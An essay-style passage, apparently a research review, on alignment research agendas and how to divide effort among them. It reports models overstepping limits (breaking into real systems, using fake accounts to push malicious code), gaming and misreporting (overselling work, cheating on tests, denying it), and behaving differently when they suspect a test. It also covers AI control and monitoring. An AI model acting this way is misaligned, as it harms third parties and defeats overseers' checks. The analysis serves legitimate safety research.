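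A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic tried to find out how often the suspicion matters by examining models' internal activity during its behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of testing shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic published little or nothing about how this affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers don't know whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

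The worst incident happened in July 2026, during a test in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

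Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had found that it behaved roughly like Opus 4.8 in alignment tests. After this and other incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. No formula converts a result such as 9 bad runs out of 43 into a probability of catastrophe, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes", though he tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2.

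Anthropic had also found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, found no other case as severe.

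Neither four incidents in 481 million transcripts nor 9 in 43 is the rate at which models misbehave in ordinary use. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, since only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. The 9 in 43 comes from UK AISI's test, which gave the model an unusually good chance, without the safeguards of a general release. A useful rate would count only the occasions when a model could have done serious harm, and nobody has published one.

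### Two readings of the same models

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues that companies are already succeeding at making models follow their developers' intentions. In one experiment he discusses, a model running a trading account traded illegally on inside information under pressure from its managers. He thinks it had guessed what they wanted. When researchers clearly instructed models for or against such behaviour, the rate rose to nearly 100% or fell to nearly 0%. He also cites a project that reduced a model's lies from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector. The model did not learn to fool the detector, even though the researchers never updated it.

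His main argument is that models' written reasoning contained no plans to take over the world, although their training data is full of stories about such plans. In his view, models in 2025 were not clever enough to hide such thoughts, so the thoughts were probably absent. He saw no reason for them to appear suddenly later.

Some of his evidence is weaker now. He wrote that models admit to cheating when asked, but *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI later caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it. The argument from written reasoning is also weaker than it was in 2025. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster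 than they had expected.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt (2026) describes months of work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he had one copy review another's work, the reviewer's verdict could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that training causes it by rewarding work that looks good to the grader. He does not think the models have a coherent hidden goal or intend sabotage.

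Greenblatt admits that he uses AIs in unusual ways that make these problems more common. A company employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* without disputing any of its particular claims. The two sides sometimes disagree about what to call the same behaviour. One reader of Garriga-Alonso's essay had asked a model for quotations from a document, and it made them up. He thought the model had tried to look good at his expense, while others saw an ordinary error.

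Both accounts can be right, because they mostly concern different tasks. Models behave best on short tasks that people can check, and Greenblatt's complaints are mostly about long ones that people can't. Alignment research mostly consists of long tasks that are hard to check, so his evidence is more relevant to Leike's plan of having AI do that research. It also fits Wentworth's warning about "slop", so it raises a problem for control too.

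### Which agendas the record favours

Most of these facts are evidence about how badly people need an agenda, not about whether it will succeed. The July incident strengthens the case for control because it shows that a model can harm people without any long-term plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes that incident and the break-ins to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company responded in part by improving containment and monitoring, which is control work. But the decline that Taylor and colleagues report suggests that monitoring may work for a shorter time than control researchers hoped.

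Similarly, if models recognise tests, people have more reason to look inside them, but that does not make interpretability tools any better at finding what matters. The behaviour of deployed models has almost no bearing on whether agent foundations or ARC's theory will succeed.

### How much good behaviour should move anyone

A simple calculation shows why a good test result can be weak evidence. Suppose a model is either aligned or only recognises tests and behaves well during them, and that someone considers the two equally likely. An aligned model behaves well in a test with probability 0.9. A model that only recognises tests does so with probability 0.7, because it misses some of them. If the model behaves well, Bayes' rule gives

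P(aligned | good behaviour) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%.

The result moved the estimate by only six percentage points. The earlier essay *Alignment By Default* gave a 10% chance of ending up with aligned AI without special effort. Someone who began at that estimate would move to 12.5%.

Repeating the test helps only if a model that recognises one test might miss another. Ten independent good results would raise the even prior to about 93%. But if a model that recognises one test will recognise them all, nine more good results after the first leave the estimate at 56%.

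Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour in this example. An aligned model misbehaves with probability 0.1 and a test-recogniser with probability 0.3, so one bad result lowers the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to 25%. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly advise, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

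An aligned model and a test-recogniser differ most when they take a situation to be real. Suppose that in such situations an aligned model behaves well with probability 0.9 and a test-recogniser with probability 0.2. Good behaviour then raises the estimated probability that a model is aligned from 50% to about 82%, and bad behaviour lowers it to about 11%. The most useful experiment would therefore compare a model's behaviour in matched situations, some of which it takes to be real and others to be tests. cheema calls consistent behaviour across the two "evaluation invariance" and wants Anthropic to measure it.

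Such an experiment is getting harder to run. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, only about 40 of every 1,000 runs are free of that suspicion. Even good behaviour in all 40 would be compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of about 7%. Researchers could suppress the suspicion, as Anthropic did when it steered Sonnet 4.5, or study records of real use, where they cannot control the situation.

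The July incident also shows that a model does not always behave better when it suspects a situation is simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The model may be using the simulation as an excuse, so researchers cannot rely only on what it writes about whether the situation is real to sort the runs.

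The drop in sandbox escapes is hard to interpret because it may be partly due to models recognising tests. Awareness of testing shaped the choices of Mythos 5.2 more often than those of its predecessors. Even before Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised tests, XenoSpectrum reports.

### Does any of it bear on superintelligence?

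The reader who complained to Garriga-Alonso about invented quotations also doubted that such quotations had much to do with what a superintelligent system would do. On this view, a present model could not seize power if it tried, so a misaligned model that understood this would behave much like an aligned one. If both would behave well with probability 0.9, then seeing good behaviour does not change a 50% prior that the model is aligned.

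Anyone who takes this position has to apply it to bad behaviour as well. If good behaviour is no evidence about superintelligence because both kinds of model are equally likely to show it, then both kinds are also equally likely to misbehave, and the July incident is no evidence either. A pessimist can consistently say that good behaviour is weak evidence and bad behaviour is strong evidence, as in the calculation above, but not that only bad behaviour counts. The reader was consistent, because he doubted that his own complaint was relevant.

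The position is also too strong, because companies will build later systems from earlier ones and will probably use earlier models to do some of the work. Greenblatt takes a middle view. He thinks present misbehaviour is some evidence about future alignment, though the relationship is complicated, and also evidence about how carefully AI companies work when rushed.

### The argument that lessons transfer

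Garriga-Alonso expects developers to use each aligned model to help supervise and align the next. The argument from today's models to superintelligence needs four premises.

1. Today's models mostly try to do what their developers intend.
2. Each generation is similar enough to the last that methods which worked before will usually work again.
3. An aligned model can judge its more capable successor well enough to help align it.
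4. When a method does fail, people notice and correct the failure before building on it.

Anthropic relies on a more modest form of this argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its current ones. That claim covers one generation of models, and superintelligence may be many generations away. If alignment has a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. If people catch and fix four out of five failures, those chances rise to 99% and about 90%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many failures people notice.

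The 2026 record gives some evidence that successive generations of models are similar. Before the incidents, Anthropic had described both motivated reasoning and harmful pursuit of narrow tasks in its reports on earlier models. The same kinds of failure appeared again, though the tests did not predict how serious they would be. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, which suggests that these problems come from training methods that companies share and that a fix might work widely. If the improvement in the sandbox tests is real, Anthropic also reduced a serious problem within months.

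There are good reasons to doubt the argument too. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that models' capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale, and Soares's sharp left turn is an extreme version of that. Models are also becoming more aware of when they are being tested, so the evidence that they are aligned may get weaker with each generation even if test scores improve. Greenblatt's observations threaten the premise about successors most directly, because a model that can be fooled by another model's confident account of its own work is a poor judge of a more capable one.

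The argument works best for the next generation or two of models, while people can still check the results. Beyond that, it depends on AI judging AI in work that people can't check, where the present evidence is worst.

### Predictions people could check

Some disagreements between the agendas would show up well before superintelligence. These five forecasts would be informative if people committed to them in advance.

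1. **Honest work on hard-to-check tasks.** In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and 45% that they would almost disappear. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree. Leike's plan needs them to disappear there too. Researchers could set models research problems whose answers they have not published, and see whether the models disclose the flaws in their own attempts.
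2. **The same conduct in tests and real use.** If Garriga-Alonso is right, the gap between the two should stay small as models improve. If good scores come from recognising tests, it should widen.
3. **Warnings from inside the model.** Interpretability researchers could use a new model's internal activity to predict which kinds of misconduct will appear after release, including kinds that behavioural tests missed. Ambitious researchers would also have to explain why the misconduct occurs.
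4. **How long safeguards last.** Control needs monitoring to keep catching most attempts at serious harm over several more generations. UK AISI could repeat its tests on each new model and publish the trend.
5. **Rare failures.** ARC's method should eventually estimate how often a small trained network fails in situations too rare for sampling to find. Researchers could check the estimate by running the network an enormous number of times.

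Greenblatt's forecasts are for April 2027. Greenblatt also expects improvement on tasks that people can check, so seeing it would not favour either side. Results on hard-to-check tasks matter more, but they will take longer to establish because experts will disagree about how good the work is.

Agent foundations researchers have made the fewest forecasts of this kind. Soares could add one by naming the levels of capability that AI would have to pass without a sharp left turn for him to change his mind.

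## How a field should divide its effort among rival programmes

Forecasts like these would help rank the agendas, but a funder also has to decide how to divide researchers and money among them. Giving everything to the top-ranked agenda is often a mistake. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way in 2016, when it gave MIRI a grant partly to keep an unusual approach going. Philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to work out when a community should spread its effort, and these models also show which facts about the alignment agendas matter most.

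### Why the best agenda should not get everyone

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building could reveal this molecule's structure, so they never succeed. Although each chemist chose sensibly, the group would have done better if some of them had built models.

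The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose 30 alignment researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B, whose chances of success with *n* researchers are

A: 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/10))

B: 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/10))

In this example, programme A is twice as likely to succeed as programme B with the same number of researchers. With all 30 researchers on A, its chance of success is 57%, of which the thirtieth researcher adds only 0.3 percentage points. If she moved to B, she would give it a 2.9% chance of success. B's success makes a difference only if A fails, which happens about 43% of the time. If the two programmes' chances are independent, her work there would therefore add about 1.2 points to the chance that at least one succeeds, four times what she was adding on A.

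Moving ten researchers to B leaves A with a 0.52 chance of success and gives B a 0.19 chance. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds depends on how correlated their successes are.

| Relation between the agendas | All 30 on A | 20 on A and 10 on B |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot both succeed | 0.57 | 0.52 + 0.19 = 0.71 |
| Their successes are independent | 0.57 | 1 − (0.48 × 0.81) = 0.61 |
| B succeeds only where A does | 0.57 | 0.52 |

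Kitcher assumed that both methods cannot succeed, which keeps the algebra simple. If *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the highest chances the two methods can reach, and *k* measures how quickly they respond to extra people, the best number to put on the better method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

Here *k* is 0.1, so the formula gives 18 or 19 researchers on A. Kitcher wrote that he could reach similar conclusions without his simplifying assumption, but the last row of the table shows that they don't hold for every pair of agendas. The 20–10 split beats putting everyone on A only if at least 27% of B's chance of success falls in cases where A fails.

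A researcher can accept all this and still not want to work on B herself. In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer distinguish whether a scientist should work on a theory from whether it would be good for science if somebody did. She can therefore think that work on B would be good for science without thinking that she should do it. Christiano takes roughly this position when he directs ARC and also says that many people should continue the existing work on alignment.

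### How rewards can spread people out

Kitcher found that ambitious scientists might divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose the researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful agenda has an equal chance of getting it. If all 30 work on A, each has a 1.9% chance of winning (57% ÷ 30). The first to move to B would have a 2.9% chance, so people start to move. They stop when 24 are on A and six are on B, because each then has about a 2.3% chance and nobody gains by switching. If the agendas cannot both succeed, the community's chance of success is then 68%, compared with 57% when everyone was on A and 71% with the best possible division.

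Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats the priority rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes. Under this rule, scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and none to a rival who was about to make it. Strevens argues that the rule is especially efficient when a second success would add little, as with a second discovery of the structure of DNA. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes a related scheme of his that rewards scientists according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. Someone who joins a crowded project raises that chance very little, so she has a reason to join a different one.

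Alignment researchers can't rely on prizes to divide their effort well. Kitcher's account of such rewards assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, and nobody can yet do that for aligning superintelligence. Researchers get jobs and credit for results that others can recognise now, and Berg and colleagues suspect this is one reason people favour interpretability and evaluations. Too many ambitious researchers may choose agendas whose progress is easy to measure, so a funder who wants a different division has to pay for it deliberately.

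A second success would also be very valuable in alignment, because if one method failed without anyone noticing, another that worked for different reasons could prevent a disaster. Even repeating an earlier result is valuable, since developers may rely heavily on that result. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that rewarding only the first discoverer systematically discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, so funders would have to reward replication separately.

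### Knowing what others are doing

Scientists also need to know how crowded each project is. Muldoon and Weisberg tested this with a simulation of 500 scientists choosing between two projects. The projects had the same maximum chance of success and the same reward, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. The scientists were scattered over a map where distance represented difficulty of communication. Each could see only what others within a certain radius were working on.

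The scientists divided themselves well between the two projects when each could see all the others, which took a vision radius of about 24 units. At a radius of 12 or less, most worked on the easier project, although there were enough scientists to make the harder one worthwhile. Below 7, nobody worked on the harder project. The exact thresholds depended on how densely the scientists were packed.

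Agent foundations is small enough for most of its researchers to know each other's work, but a funder also needs to know what companies and private projects are working on. MIRI kept most of its 2017 research private, so outsiders could not tell which ideas it was already covering. Publishing staff numbers and broad research aims would help outsiders see where effort is going without revealing any technical results.

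Some agendas also need a minimum number of people before they can make much progress, a case Kitcher considered as well. Suppose A has at most a 60% chance of success and B at most 30%, and each reaches its maximum with 12 researchers, but the first few on either achieve very little. If the two are independent, putting 18 people on A and 12 on B would give a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for putting all 30 on A. But if everyone starts on A, nobody moves, because under Kitcher's formula for such cases one person who moved to B alone would have only a 0.6% chance of a prize, while each person on A has 2%.

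If six people moved together, each would have a 2.5% chance, and others would then gain by following. Kitcher therefore thought that laboratory directors who can take a whole team with them might be useful. A funder could do the same by starting a team in a neglected agenda instead of giving one researcher a fellowship.

Moving people between programmes also takes time, because a specialist in training neural networks may need years to become useful in mathematical logic. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as individual incentives. A funder can influence that division more cheaply through training and recruitment, before people specialise.

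### Communication and stubbornness

Kitcher and Strevens treat the chances of success as known, but Kevin Zollman has studied communities that have to discover which option is better while they use it. In one of his models, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, though they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives the treatment she currently prefers to 1,000 patients, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

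With a difference this small, the new treatment will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46% of batches. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor instead hears only from her two neighbours in a ring, some are likely to keep using the treatment long enough for its advantage to appear. In Zollman's model, sparser networks took longer to agree but more often settled on the better treatment.

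In 1954 a gastroenterologist called Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but Palmer had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about 30 years later and won a Nobel Prize for it. If fewer researchers had known about Palmer's study, more of them might have kept working on the idea.

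Stubborn researchers can protect a community in the same way, because they keep testing an option after bad results. But Zollman found that stubbornness and poor communication together can be worse than either alone, because the community may then never agree.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of values. For ten doctors, the benefit of poor communication fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 is misleading only about 5% of the time. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between treatments, the ring reached the right answer 100% of the time and the fully connected network 99.12%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, compared with 20 for the connected network.

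They conclude that less communication helps only when learning is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data per round and options that are almost equally good. Even then, they think researchers would do better to share everything and either keep investigating both options or demand more data before settling on one. In a later survey, Zollman (2025) himself calls the relationship between networks and belief quite complex.

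Alignment seems to fall within that narrow range, since the field is small and good evidence is scarce. But the doctors learn directly whether patients recover, while alignment researchers see only results on proxy tasks. If a proxy is misleading, more data will make everyone more confident of the wrong answer, however the researchers share their results. This is a better reason to protect some dissenters than to restrict communication. The dissenters should also use different evidence, because someone who stubbornly ignores the same misleading results learns nothing new.

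### Mavericks and followers

The models so far assume that everyone already knows the options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists who have to find promising approaches. Each point on a map is a way of studying a topic, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the map is flat, with two hills. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Groups of mavericks did far better than groups of followers or groups of scientists who ignored each other, and adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive.

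In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) traced much of the apparent benefit of diversity to errors in the computer code. For example, the scientists who ignored each other were supposed to keep walking across flat ground, but the program made them stand still 98% of the time. Groups of ten of these scientists took an average of 6,075 steps to find both hills. Ten scientists wandering at random took 249, though Alexander and colleagues had made climbing easier for them once they reached a hill.

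On more complicated maps, whether dividing labour helps depends on the shape of the land, and Alexander and colleagues think scientists may be unable to know that shape. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also blames the original result on implausible modelling choices. In her own model, however, combining researchers who explore with researchers who follow does help, with one restriction.

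These models therefore give little reason to reserve any particular share of the alignment budget for unusual ideas. Nobody knows how many good approaches remain undiscovered or whether they resemble the existing ones. The case for funding unusual ideas is stronger if every current agenda will probably fail, as Soares thinks, than if existing methods mostly need more work.

### Covering different assumptions

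In the allocation example, splitting people between A and B was worse than putting everyone on A if B could succeed only where A did. A funder should therefore look at what each agenda assumes. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for this in *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017). Nobody knows what advanced AI will be like, so she wanted different teams to work under different assumptions, to make it more likely that at least some of the assumptions are right.

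Two agendas can look different and still share an assumption. Ambitious interpretability and ARC's theory would probably both fail if explaining a network turned out to be vastly harder than training one. Only ambitious interpretability also needs people to understand the explanation. Agent foundations doesn't rely on explaining networks, though its results still have to apply to them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project invites work on specific problems to which researchers from several agendas can contribute. *Learning Theory*, AISI's description of one research area, includes both theoretical and experimental questions. One is whether a few measurements taken during training can predict when a model will develop deceptive goals. Another is how quickly models forget safety rules during further training, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that speed. A third is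 whether Vanessa Kosoy's work, which began in agent foundations, can provide guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware.

The questions call for quite different methods, which protects AISI if one technique fails. But most of them depend on theory being able to describe how large networks learn, and AISI acknowledges that no concise, predictive theory connects the simple steps of training with the behaviour they produce. If no such theory is possible, many of these projects will fail together. Funding ten of them would therefore be a weaker hedge than funding five alongside five AI control projects, which can work without a theory of learning.

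The calculation changes again if the agendas have to succeed together. Control gains time, but somebody still has to use it to find an alignment method. Wentworth's reader assumed something similar in the two-stage model, where people have to survive both early AI and superintelligence. If A and B are both necessary and their chances of success are independent, putting all 30 researchers on A gives no chance of overall success. The 20–10 split gives 0.52 × 0.19, or about 10%, and an even split gives 0.47 × 0.23, or about 11%. It can therefore make sense to put half the researchers on an agenda that is only half as likely to succeed as the other.

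People who disagree about control often disagree about whether it could succeed largely by itself or is valuable only in combination with something else. Someone who thinks that good behaviour in early AI is enough to produce trustworthy successors may take the first view. Wentworth would take the second, because he thinks control leaves most of the problem unsolved. They could agree on the probability that control works and still recommend very different budgets.

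### Deadlines and harmful research

Short deadlines weaken the case for diversity. If each researcher can finish only half as much work before superintelligence arrives, putting all 30 on A gives a 47% chance of success, while the 20–10 split gives 45% if the successes are independent. With the full time, the split was better by four points. It loses that advantage because less work has been done on A, so its returns have not diminished much.

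Kitcher reached a similar result for theories. Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and *q*₁ is larger. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. If people divide the work, they have a chance *p* of finding out which is true, which is worth *u*₂. Dividing is better when

*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁

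With probabilities of 60% and 40%, concentrating is worth 0.2*u*₁. If finding out is worth half as much as *u*₁ and has a 50% chance of happening in time, dividing is worth 0.25*u*₁. If a deadline reduces that chance to 30%, dividing is worth only 0.15*u*₁.

But nobody knows the deadline, and agendas differ in how much time they need. An agenda that takes 20 years is useless if superintelligence arrives in three, but it may be the best option if governments halt AI development. A funder can reasonably support some slow work in case there is time to finish it. The share that slow work gets should depend on how likely that is and on whether people could still start the work later. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploring an idea suits projects that give quick feedback, but it would end most slow agendas before they produced anything.

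The models also leave out the harm that some alignment research could do, and count a failed agenda only as wasted effort. Jan Kulveit argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control might prevent medium-sized disasters that would have frightened people into acting, while failing to prevent the largest ones. Ngo has raised a similar worry about other agendas, complaining that practical safety research has helped companies advance towards human-level AI.

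In the example with independent successes, moving ten researchers to B raised the chance of success by four percentage points. If their work also lowered humanity's chances by four points in some other way, that would cancel the benefit. Backing more agendas does not protect a funder from this kind of loss, because one agenda can do harm even if another succeeds.

Kulveit's argument depends on a disaster making people much more careful. After the July 2026 incident, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk and improved its containment and monitoring, a much smaller response than halting development. A worse incident might have a greater effect, but it would also harm more people, and nobody can be sure it would stay medium-sized. These are good reasons for control researchers to publicise the attacks they prevent, so that people still get the warning, but weaker reasons to stop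 preventing attacks.

### What AI labour changes

All these calculations take the number of researchers as fixed, but AI systems now do a growing share of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how safely people can automate research depends largely on how easily they can evaluate it. Experiments provide feedback on some alignment research, and formal methods can check proofs. For the rest, which he calls conceptual research, people have to rely on "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy and in forecasts of the distant future. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress in such work.

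Carlsmith therefore wants people to automate experimental alignment research first. Many AIs could work in parallel to test ways of supervising other AIs, look for signs of scheming and study how behaviour learned on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. The results would later help people judge AI's conceptual work. He warns that a scheming AI could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly, and that companies may not allow enough time or computing power. Greenblatt's experience with models that oversell their work suggests that even experiments need careful checking.

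AI labour could make it best to move researchers away from the agenda it helps most. Suppose A is an agenda whose results are easy to check, and AI makes each researcher on it ten times as productive, while B is conceptual and gets no help. A's chance of success with *n* researchers becomes 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*)), so six people are enough to bring it close to its maximum of 60%. If the successes are independent, the best division is now six people on A and 24 on B, which gives a 71% chance that at least one succeeds. Leaving 20 on A and ten on B gives 68%.

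Hiring more people for A, where each of them now achieves much more, makes sense if extra work can keep raising A's chance of success. It also makes sense to work on A first if its results would help people evaluate B, as Carlsmith hopes. But if A's remaining risk is that its central assumption is false, more labour won't remove it, and people are more useful where AI cannot yet replace them.

Mathematics seems to be among the easiest alignment work to automate. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with its size. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This helps ARC and agent foundations, because some of their theorems may now take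 days to prove instead of years.

Long before the model refuted the hypothesis, computer scientists had stated it exactly, so a program could check whether the proof refuted it. In agent foundations, finding the right statement is often the hard part. MIRI's researchers proved that their algorithm for logical induction meets a precise standard. A computer could check that proof, but not whether the standard describes the kind of good reasoning that safety requires. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had objected to an earlier MIRI standard on those grounds.

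AI can help with definitions too, because an objection to a definition is often a piece of mathematics that people can check. A researcher could propose a definition of honest behaviour and ask AI systems to find an obviously dishonest program that satisfies it. She can verify any example they find and use it to improve the definition. If they find none, that is some evidence for the definition, but she still has to recognise dishonesty in cases nobody has described. Part of B's work would then be easy to check, and people could concentrate on proposing definitions and judging the strange cases that AI finds. ARC could use people to do this now, since it still lacks a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants to reward.
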